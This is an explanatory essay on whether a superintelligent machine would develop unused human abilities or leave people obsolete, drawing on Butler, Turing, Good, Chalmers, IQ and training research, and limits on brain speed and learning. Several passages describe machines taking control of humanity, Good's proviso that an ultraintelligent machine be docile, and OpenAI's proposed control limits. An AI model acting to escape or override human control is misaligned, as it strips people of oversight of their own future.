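# Could a superintelligent machine make humans smarter, or would it make them obsolete?

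## What the question asks, and where it came from

A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms humans in almost every domain of interest. Nobody has yet built a machine that experts agree is superintelligent, but people have argued since the nineteenth century about how one would affect human thinking. Some expect it to find and develop abilities that people now leave unused. Others expect the limits of the brain to leave humans permanently inferior, and perhaps without work, power or a say in their own future.

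These expectations could both come true, because people become smarter by improving on what they were before, while whether they become obsolete depends largely on how they compare with the machines. A generation could understand twice as much mathematics as its parents did and still have nothing to add to the field, because the machines had gone further.

### What counts as superintelligence

The definition is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, from 2014, and Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, quote it in their survey of how artificial intelligence might improve human minds. A decade earlier Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had asked for an intellect far better than the ablest people at nearly everything, wisdom and dealing with others as much as original science. That excludes some tempting candidates. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess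 champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. The scientific community does things that no single scientist could do, but Bostrom thought it too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and in many fields it does worse than one person. (Nobody can hold a conversation with it, for instance.)

Erler and Müller also use the term "narrow superintelligence" for programs that vastly surpass people in one area but can't work outside it. Their examples are Deep Blue, which Bostrom had been less willing to call superintelligent, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. Because narrow systems already exist, they are the closest thing we have to evidence about living alongside a superior mind.

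Bostrom's definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It could run on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and a sufficiently altered human being would qualify too. The philosopher David Chalmers sets a higher threshold for superintelligence in *The Singularity* (2010). He defines "AI" as at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, as at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. People might learn from an AI+ as they would from a brilliant colleague, but they might learn very little from an AI++, just as mice have learned very little from us. Chalmers concedes that his scale assumes intelligence is a single property that can be compared between systems, which a critic could deny.

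### Ways a machine could improve human thinking

A machine could teach people, giving them new knowledge or skills. It could serve as a tool that helps them get better results while they have it. Or it could help alter the brain itself, for example through a drug, a genetic change, or a brain-computer interface (a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it).

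Erler and Müller define human enhancement as a technological intervention that either improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond the normal range or gives them a capability that unenhanced people lack. A calculator seems to do neither. Someone who uses one for a long multiplication gets the right answer but is no better at arithmetic afterwards, because the calculator did the arithmetic. Erler and Müller therefore place enhancement, which changes the person, within a wider category called intellectual augmentation, which includes every improvement in decision-making and mental performance.

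Teaching fits this scheme a little awkwardly because, although it changes the person, ordinary teaching mostly moves people within the normal range. On Erler and Müller's wording, a machine tutor would enhance ordinary adults if it took them well past anything human teachers had achieved, even without intervening directly in the brain. Bringing a struggling pupil up to the average would not be enhancement. How far a tutor could take people depends on their unused potential, meaning ability that a human brain could reach with better knowledge, training or treatment but has not reached.

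The type of device also doesn't settle which side of the line it falls on. Erler and Müller describe two proposals for an artificial moral adviser. One would take the user's stated values, work out what they imply and recommend an action, like a calculator for ethics. The other would ask questions, as Socrates did, until the user had thought the matter through. The second design is meant to teach, so its user should still reason better after switching it off.

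Erler and Müller themselves discuss a standing objection to the calculator example. According to the extended mind thesis, an object outside the skull can become part of a person's mind. The philosopher Andy Clark requires that the object be reliably available, that the person trust its information more or less automatically, and that the information be easy to access when needed. A phone in the pocket might meet these conditions. If it does, its calculator is part of its owner's mind, and the owner has become better at multiplication. Erler and Müller call the thesis controversial and don't rely on it much. It also matters less to the question of obsolescence than it might seem, because even if a phone is part of its owner's mind, an employer who needs multiplication done can buy a phone without hiring anyone.

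### Not needed for what?

People are obsolete when nobody needs them any more, so the answer depends on what they might be needed for. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good raised three possibilities. He foresaw unemployment because the main machines would design efficient low-grade robots, so people would not be needed for work. He thought the machines could also make useful political and economic suggestions, and would have to, to make up for the problems their existence caused. Taken far enough, that would mean people were not needed for decisions. And once machines could tackle the hardest problems of science, "human scientists might have to take a back seat", so people would not be needed for discovery.

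These can happen separately. Good's robots take their orders from people, so his unemployed humans would still be in charge of something. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom gives machines a larger role in decisions. Someone unsure how to judge an outcome could ask a superintelligence to estimate how people would have judged it if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and better brains. People would then contribute only their wishes. In the reverse case, a country could keep human judges and legislators because its constitution requires them, long after machines had taken over its laboratories.

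Journalists were already separating some of these worries in the 1960s. In the Fortune magazine article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) listed mass unemployment and the relegation of most people to a humiliating inferiority as separate fears. Burck dismissed the first and expected computers to keep the American economy growing. But even with full employment, most people could still be relegated to an inferior position, which might not be worth having even if it paid.

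### Butler, Turing and Good

The idea that machines could surpass humans is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves, which would one day serve machines as intellect serves humans. "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race," he wrote, and he expected man to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

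Butler at first described this arrangement as comfortable. Domesticated humans would continue to exist, "nay even to improve", and would probably live better than in their wild state. He reasoned that machines depend on people to build, feed and repair them, so they would have the same interest in treating people well as farmers have in treating their livestock well. He added that this would hold only until machines could reproduce without help. Yet he ended by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine. He returned to the theme in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which raises the prospect of humans being "gradually superseded by our own creatures".

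In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk on BBC radio called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. Most of it describes how a human schoolmaster might educate a machine, using one key to signal pleasure and another to signal pain. In the last paragraph Turing considers what would follow if the method worked. He expected intellectuals to oppose it for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to keep one's intelligence up to the standard set by the machines. He predicted in the same sentence that the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and he did not say how anyone would keep up. The machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he thought we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

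*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning Turing gave the same year. In it, he imagined that people did keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He therefore expected people to feel a loss of standing even if they kept control of the machines.

Good sketched the mechanism in 1959, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) reproduces in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. His famous version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such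 a machine early. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

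This takes away much of the comfort in Butler's letter. He had counted on machines needing people to make more machines, and in Good's argument people are needed for the design of the first one only. (Somebody may still have to dig the metals and run the factories, for a while.)

Chalmers later separated Good's argument from a second one about speed. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, though physical limits would stop the process well before speed became infinite. Chalmers points out that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion don't require each other, and humans would experience them quite differently. A mind that was only faster might have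 no ideas that a patient person couldn't eventually follow, but nothing in Good's argument implies that people could follow the ideas of a more intelligent one.

### Chalmers's four outcomes

Chalmers asks what place humans would have in a world with AI+ or AI++ in it, and finds four options.

The first is extinction. Under isolation, humans survive but have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one of them lives in a virtual world. Under inferiority, humans share a world with the machines and interact with them as the lesser party. The last is integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by first copying them into software (whole brain emulation) and then enhancing the copy. Integration might be how AI+ first comes about, or it might come later, provided by machines designed to value human enhancement.

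The people Butler compares to domestic animals belong under inferiority. So do the people in Good's 1965 paper, if the machine is docile, although they would presumably be healthy and rich. Turing's intellectuals, who struggle to keep up, are harder to place because their category would depend on whether they succeeded.

Chalmers sorts outcomes by where humans stand relative to machines, so humans who improve a great deal but remain far behind fall under inferiority, along with humans who haven't improved at all. A superintelligent teacher could therefore help its pupils improve greatly without changing their category.

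### AI in late 2026

The best AI systems of late 2026 write software, do cybersecurity work, carry out fairly long tasks on their own and attempt research mathematics, but no system is generally agreed to be superintelligent. On 21 November a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported the claim two days later. Raj also quotes Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, who thinks the remaining gaps are in specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and no longer in intelligence. Those gaps look large in ordinary work. The research organisation METR measures AI by how long its test tasks would take a human, and some forecasters extend its chart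 to predict systems that complete years of human work by next year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam compares such forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, though he had little data from Anthropic. He finds that the real research tasks AI can handle are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the discrepancy is growing. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, which need an answer that a program can mark. In 1962 Good guessed that superintelligent AI would arrive in 1978. According to the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts now expect it perhaps as soon as next year.

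OpenAI also describes superintelligence as something still to come. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and "as human capabilities grow". In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. OpenAI suggests assessing the machine's intelligence with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests, but it names no measure for human intelligence.

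## The view that a superintelligence could develop unused human ability

OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence could rise as human capabilities grow, which assumes that human capabilities have room to grow. Some people hope that a superintelligence would find that room and help people fill it. Their hope needs four premises:

1. People perform below what their brains allow.
2. The shortfall has causes that a better intelligence could find.
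3. That intelligence could pass on what it finds in a form people can use.
4. It would be willing to.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. This section tests only the first, and later sections cover the rest. The second premise depends largely on what AI can do for neuroscience and genetics. The third depends on whether people learn from game-playing programs and AI tutors, and on whether a human mind can understand whatever a greater one discovers. The fourth is part of the dispute over whether machines would come to dominate.

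The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, treats intelligence as a basic potential that people have developed to different degrees. A technology could raise that potential or help people develop more of what they already have. Nyholm thinks AI is unlikely to reduce anyone's basic potential soon, because that would presumably take evolutionary changes to the brain, but that people who hand over too many tasks might develop less of it. If so, people who got better practice than they get now might develop more of it. The first premise requires only this kind of improvement, with the brain left as it is.

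### What Bostrom promises

In a 2003 paper, while discussing whether to hurry or delay superintelligence, Bostrom writes that it could create opportunities for people "to vastly increase our own intellectual and emotional capabilities". He doesn't explain how. He also lists technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop quickly, including fine control of mood and motivation and the copying of brains into software. Those would change or replace the brain, so we learn little from them about whether people fully use the brains they have.

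Bostrom (2009) says more about existing brains in *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge. He lists several ways to improve them: education, better methods and concepts, infant nutrition, cleaner air and water, sleep, exercise, and the prevention of diseases that affect the brain. Many children still don't eat or sleep properly, so in these cases the shortfall is real, and its causes are already known without a superintelligence to discover them. Bostrom also includes improvements to groups, such as peer review and the convention that scientists shouldn't make personal attacks when they argue.

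The same essay predicts that biological brains might eventually stop being the main seat of intelligence on Earth. Bostrom evidently sees no conflict between that and recommending that people make themselves smarter. In the 2003 paper he says the machine would help only if its makers gave it philanthropic goals, and he warns that they might build it to serve only themselves. It might then develop the abilities of only a few people.

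### Better thinking with the same brain

Researchers were making a more modest case long before anyone expected a superintelligence soon. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist Licklider describes a study in which he was the only subject. In 1957 he tried to record what he did during his working hours. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think: looking for information, calculating, plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the figures, because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they involved.

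If a computer had done all the preparation, he could have spent the whole day on real thinking instead of 15 percent of it, which is nearly seven times as much (100 ÷ 15 ≈ 6.7). That figure is an upper limit, and it comes from one man who admitted that his sample was inadequate. Some of the preparation may also have helped him think, since people do get ideas while plotting graphs. And the extra thinking might not have been any better.

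Licklider wanted people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. He compared the partnership to the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which can't survive without each other. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the partnership might last "10 or 500 years" before then.

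Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who went on to invent the computer mouse, came closer to stating the first premise. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) claimed that what people achieved intellectually at the time was unlikely to be "intelligence limited". People apply their basic abilities through the artifacts, language (including the concepts they think with), methods, and training that their culture gives them. Someone from a society without cars may have all the basic abilities of a city driver and still be unable to drive through traffic. Engelbart thought that training could close the gap if it proceeded in small steps, because the mind neither learns nor acts in large leaps. A superintelligent teacher would presumably have to teach its discoveries in similarly small steps.

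Engelbart's main example is a writing machine that copies passages from old drafts when the writer runs a pen-like reader over them. Besides saving typing, it lets the writer put down thoughts in any order and sort them out later, and so manage a more complicated argument than before. Improving a basic step such as copying text lets people reorganise the larger tasks that depend on it. Engelbart expected a research programme built on such chains of improvement to increase intellectual effectiveness about as much as personal travel had improved since the days of horses and sailing boats. Word processors have since given almost everyone a version of his machine, but everyday office writing has probably not improved that much.

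Engelbart accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" for his aim, but denied that he was trying to raise anyone's native intelligence. He attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system of person, tools, language and methods. This complicates the distinction between changing a person and handing them a tool, because the writer in Engelbart's example keeps the new concepts, methods and training even when away from the machine.

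The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge went further and proposed amplifying human intelligence as a way to reach superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) says this is probably much easier than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Those marks would reflect the abilities of the person and the computer together. So far, pure AI has advanced much faster than amplification. Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but he gave up that hope while writing. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite, and Vinge noted that they would still have competitive instincts that evolved in a deadlier world.

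### Falling short of one's own standards

Nobody knows how much a human brain allows, so unused ability is easier to identify in ethics, where people can fall short of what they themselves think right. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with someone who cares about the environment but often puts her empty cup in the wrong bin, because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the rubbish from each bin goes. Governments make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. In the 1990s they imposed military quarantines for outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India, but not for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which made more people ill and killed more of them.

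Giubilini and Savulescu propose a moral adviser that works from its user's stated values. A user who can't state her principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the program would work out rules from her answers. Their model for the adviser is the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows every relevant fact and judges without bias or passion. Unlike Firth's observer, the program would give conditional advice, telling the user what she ought to do given her principles.

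Such advice should help most when people lack information. But Giubilini and Savulescu also describe people whose racist intuitions distort their judgments despite their egalitarian principles, and people who judge correctly and then fail to act. Advice could correct a biased judgment in a particular case, but it wouldn't by itself remove the bias. It can also do little for someone who knows what is right and lacks the will to do it.

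In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) warn against a more extreme design, in which people leave moral decisions entirely to a machine and obey it. Its designers would have to choose an ethical theory, and there is no agreement on which is right. Moral progress also needs people who dissent, so a system built in the nineteenth century might have preserved that century's views on slavery and women. Lara and Deckers doubt that computers can make moral judgments at all, and they knew of none that was sensitive to human moral interests.

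Their alternative is a program that questions its user like Socrates. A later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021), argues that AI could do better than human teachers at making people more moral only if it aimed to strengthen people's capacity to decide for themselves. A user who merely obeyed the machine might behave better without judging any better, and the machine would then have developed no unused ability. These designs come from philosophers and have not been tested in trials, so the case that a program could remove the shortfall is weaker than the case that the shortfall exists.

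### The ten percent myth and the rise in IQ

People use far more than ten percent of their brains, contrary to the popular version of the first premise. Brain scans show activity throughout the organ, even during sleep, and damage to almost any part of it impairs a person in some way. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest, and idle tissue that used so much energy would be unlikely to evolve. A superintelligence would therefore have no dormant 90 percent to switch on. If people have unused potential, it must lie in the brain's health or in what the brain has learned to do.

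Better evidence comes from intelligence tests. Test makers set the average score at 100 and reset it whenever they revise a test. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn compared the results of people who had taken both an old test and a newer one. They scored higher on the old test because it measured them against an earlier, lower-scoring population. Flynn calculated that Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or three points a decade, and researchers have since found similar gains in many other countries. Genes can't change a population that quickly, so something in people's surroundings, perhaps schooling, nutrition, health or smaller families, must have enabled people with much the same brains to score higher.

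It is less clear what the "more" consists of. At three points a decade, an average person of a century ago would score about 70 today, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability, yet nobody believes that half of our great-grandparents were disabled. Flynn pointed out that the gains were large on abstract puzzles and on questions about what two things have in common, and small on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the correct answer on the test is that both are mammals. Flynn concluded that modern life had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, which is a real intellectual gain but much smaller than a 30-point rise in general intelligence.

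In some countries the rise has since reversed. The Norwegian economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that the scores of Norwegian men tested for military service rose among those born from 1962 to about 1975 and then fell. The same rise and fall appeared when they compared brothers within families. Because brothers have the same parents, a change in which families were having children can't explain it, and the cause must be environmental. Nyholm recounts that journalists cited the finding when asking whether AI makes people dumber, and that one proposed explanation was too much reliance on modern technology. But the decline began among men tested in the 1990s, long before people could use AI chatbots.

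The fall in scores supports the first premise nearly as well as the rise does. If scores can fall for environmental reasons, some people now perform below a level that very similar people recently reached. But the Norwegian figures leave the second premise open, because researchers still disagree about what caused the fall.

### What practice and better ideas can do

Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon (1980) reported in *Science* that an ordinary undergraduate, known as SF, reached 79 digits after practising for more than 230 hours over about a year and a half. A researcher read him random digits at one per second. If he repeated them correctly, the next sequence was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter.

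SF was a keen runner, and he had begun to hear groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He used ages and dates for groups that made no sense as times, and then combined the groups into larger ones. One student is a very small sample for estimating what the average person would achieve, but the premise is about what a brain can do, and SF's memory and intelligence were average when he started. No one could have known from his first session that 79 digits were possible.

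Writing and mathematics have done something similar for whole populations. Human brains have probably changed little in the roughly five thousand years since people began to write, but someone with a pencil can multiply two ten-digit numbers, because the paper holds the intermediate results. Other gains need no paper. In the ninth century al-Khwarizmi, whose book gave algebra its name, worked without negative numbers, so he had to treat *x*² + *bx* = *c*, *x*² + *c* = *bx* and *x*² = *bx* + *c* as separate problems, each with its own method. Today's pupils accept negative numbers, write all three as *ax*² + *bx* + *c* = 0, and use one formula:

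*x* = (−*b* ± √(*b*² − 4*ac*)) / 2*a*

A fifteen-year-old can do this because she has better concepts than al-Khwarizmi had, not because she is cleverer. She can learn in a few weeks what mathematicians took centuries to find. This is the most convincing form of Engelbart's argument and the best reason to think that a superintelligence could help. If more concepts like negative numbers are still undiscovered, people may be performing far below what their brains allow.

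### Whether improvement spreads

After SF had practiced for about three months, the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, and his span dropped to about six. He had become much better at remembering digits, but his short-term memory was no bigger than before.

When practising one task improves performance on others, psychologists call it transfer. Companies selling brain-training games depend on it. Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010) tested for transfer in 11,430 people who trained online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a mixture of memory, attention and other tasks like those in commercial games, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. People improved at whatever they practised, but the training produced no clear benefit on other tests, even closely related ones. Critics could fairly object that the sessions were short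 and unsupervised.

Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues (2008) had reported a more hopeful result. Their volunteers watched a square move around a screen while listening to a series of letters, and had to report whenever the position or the letter matched the one a certain number of steps earlier. The program increased the number of steps as the volunteers improved. They gained more on tests of abstract reasoning than people who had not trained, and those who trained longer gained more. If this result had held up, it would have been the evidence the first premise most needs, because psychologists regard abstract reasoning as close to the core of general ability.

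Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training. They found no convincing improvement in reasoning or other skills remote from the training when the comparison group had also done some demanding activity. The choice of comparison group matters because people who have spent weeks on a programme expect to improve and may try harder on the final test.

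School is a more promising kind of training. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. Some of the studies they pooled used changes in the law that kept pupils in school longer, so the result can't be explained only by clever people choosing to stay on. But an IQ score combines several tests, so it can rise when people improve at only some of them. When Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) followed about a thousand Scots from the age of 11 to 70, the data best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills but not the general factor behind them.

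Human psychologists designed all of this training, and a superintelligence might design something better. The research doesn't rule that out, but the case for untapped general ability then depends on what the machine might discover, because the existing evidence for a general gain is weak. There is more support for large gains in particular skills and concepts, which people have already made, as SF, the rise in IQ and the history of algebra suggest.

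Without transfer, people would have to practice each new skill separately. Forty years of work at 2,000 hours a year comes to 80,000 hours, enough for someone who did nothing else to learn about 350 skills as demanding as SF's. A teacher who already knew the best method could presumably reduce the hours needed. Learning concepts is a better use of time, because a pupil who has learned the quadratic formula can use it on every quadratic equation.

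## The view that biology would leave humans behind

A better teacher could help people make more of their 80,000 working hours, but it couldn't make their brains faster. On the pessimistic view, brains have physical limits far below those of machines, so no help from a machine will close the gap between people and machines. The gap may even widen, because machines can keep improving after people have stopped.

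Suppose we could measure ability on a single scale. Call the most that a human brain could reach *H*, and the most that a machine could reach *M*. A perfect teacher would bring people all the way up to *H*. Machines that had reached *M* would still be ahead by *M* − *H*, and no amount of teaching would reduce that. (Altering the brain might raise *H*, which is a separate question.)

The conclusion doesn't hold for tasks where people can reach the best possible performance, because they can catch up with a superintelligence at these tasks and stay level. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence could only draw against someone who plays perfectly. Nobody has a list of such tasks, but they presumably don't include designing medicines or proving theorems.

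### Speed, power and size

In his 2014 book, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises, Bostrom says that electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can signal to each other about two million times faster. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while light, which can link processors, travels at 300 million metres per second.

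A machine with components ten million times faster wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because a neuron does much more in one firing than a transistor does in one switch. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, try to allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike. With a billion operations a second and a hundred spikes a second, the machine is still faster by a factor of:

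10⁹ / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

Such a mind would do 27 years of thinking in a day. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to illustrate what physics allows, and they admit that nobody agrees on how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron "deciding" whether to fire. The figure also depends on somebody having already found the right computation to run.

The brain runs on about 20 watts. A large data centre can draw 100 megawatts, as much as five million brains, but we can't conclude that it does as much thinking as five million people, because the brain does so much with each watt. Power is also a less strict limit on the brain than it seems. Another 20 watts would require about 400 kilocalories a day, which our ancestors might have struggled to find but most people in rich countries could easily eat.

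Size is harder to get around. An adult brain, at about 1.3 litres, has to fit in a skull, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A bigger brain would also have longer connections. Even the fastest nerve impulse takes more than a millisecond to cross a head, while light crosses a 100-metre hall in a third of a microsecond. A machine could therefore fill a warehouse and still pass signals between its parts faster than a brain passes them from one side to the other. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala points out that a digital mind can move to more powerful hardware, whereas biological humans can't drastically upgrade their brains.

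People also have limited working memory, which is the information they can hold in mind while they use it. They can usually hold seven digits, but the psychologist Nelson Cowan (2001) argued that the real capacity is about four items when experimenters stop people from rehearsing or grouping them. SF reached 79 digits by grouping them, but this didn't help him with letters. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once, or roughly 750,000 words. This is more like having several books open on a desk than holding them in mind, and language models do overlook things in long texts, but a person can look at only one page at a time.

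### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour, measured for the whole person rather than the parts, runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Zheng and Meister's simplest case is a typist. At 120 words a minute and five characters a word, an expert types ten characters a second. Written English carries about one bit per character, because the earlier letters make the next one easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. To check whether finger speed sets this limit, Zheng and Meister look at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a champion memorised one in 5.5 seconds, before starting to solve it. That is 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. Most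 of the other activities they looked at, from computer games to memorising a pack of cards, gave results between 5 and 50 bits per second.

Meanwhile, the light-sensitive cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister call the difference a paradox and don't claim to have solved it. They think part of the explanation is that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

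The result depends a good deal on how one counts information. Zheng and Meister's table gives 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages but about 13 for listening to English. The higher figure comes from a study that measured how predictable each syllable is from the one before it. The lower figure uses the typist's one bit per character, which assumes a reader who uses much more context and so can predict more of the message.

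The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover after tripping, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious because the measurements all come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they don't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Jiang thinks only experiments could show how fast such a stream is.

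A more basic problem with using the number to compare minds is that it counts choices without measuring how good they are. A chess player usually has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits. A grandmaster who thinks for three minutes scores about 0.03 bits per second. A beginner who moves after ten seconds scores about 18 times as high but still loses the game.

A machine can produce information much faster than people can take it in. A language model that writes 60 words per second, an ordinary speed, produces 300 bits per second, counting five bits per word as in the estimate for typists. That is about 14 times faster than most people read, so somebody who wants to check everything it writes will fall behind within seconds. Zheng and Meister expect that, once the last human driver retires, engineers will rebuild the roads for machines that think at kilobits per second.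 They advise people to stay off those roads, comparing them to snails on a highway.

### Copying what has been learned

Suppose a country needs 1,000 more tax lawyers, and training one takes ten years. If people learned ten times faster, training them all would still take 1,000 person-years. If one machine instead spent the full ten years learning tax law and its owners made 999 copies, the training would take ten machine-years, a hundredth as much.

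Humans pass on knowledge far more slowly than computers can copy data. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in information at the rate of a memory champion, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Passing it all on at the same rate would take another hundred years. A computer with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send a file of that size in three seconds.

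The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence writes in *machine learning futures 6* (2016) that people can compute far more than they can communicate, so they can't share much of their intelligence, while computers can share results about as fast as they produce them. He also thought that emotional intelligence might result from this limitation, which could make it hard for machines to copy.

Machines can also pool what they learn, and companies already use this to train large AI models. Many copies of the same network each process a different batch of text and calculate how the strengths of their connections should change. The system averages the changes and applies the result to every copy, so each one learns from text that only the others have processed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in 2023 that it was as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one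 of them had learned it. People can't pool learning this way because no two brains are wired alike, so a complete list of the connection strengths in a pianist's brain would be useless to anyone else.

Speed and copying also help with different things. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster still has to wait for a cell culture to grow, but 10,000 copies can run 10,000 experiments during that wait if someone provides the laboratories.

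Copies, though, share their mistakes. A thousand copies of one mathematician may all get stuck in the same place on a problem, while mathematicians with different educations might try many approaches. Most AI models also don't yet learn permanently from their daily work. A chatbot that finds a better way to explain fractions in one conversation will usually lose it afterward, unless its developer uses that conversation in later training.

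### A lifetime of reading

A person who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day for 50 years gets through

250 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 50 ≈ 2.2 billion words.

The makers of the leading AI models mostly keep the size of their training data secret. One of the largest published figures is about 36 trillion tokens, for Qwen3, a model the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, which would take more than 12,000 lifetimes of full-time reading, so no improvement in teaching would let a person read that much.

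But people don't need to. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. By then they can hold a conversation, follow an argument and understand a joke, after receiving less than a 270,000th of the words used to train Qwen3. Qwen3 learned different things, including far more facts and 119 languages and dialects, but the child learned much more from each word.

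Children also learn from what they see, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that this gives them more data than language models receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At Zheng and Meister's upper estimate of 100 megabits per second for one optic nerve, that would be about 720 terabytes, around five times as much as Qwen3's text. If all of that data counts, children aren't especially efficient learners. Zheng and Meister would reply that the brain discards nearly all of it. They also note that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so evolution can't have given the child much ready-made knowledge, although a small amount of the right information about how to learn could help a great deal.

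Humans learn language more efficiently than today's models, which is some comfort to people who think of the brain as an outdated computer, but this advantage may not last. The brain is a physical system that can learn language from 100 million words, so physics doesn't prevent a machine from doing the same. A machine that learned as efficiently as a child and could still read 27 trillion words would be far ahead of today's models.

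### Why evolution didn't make people smarter

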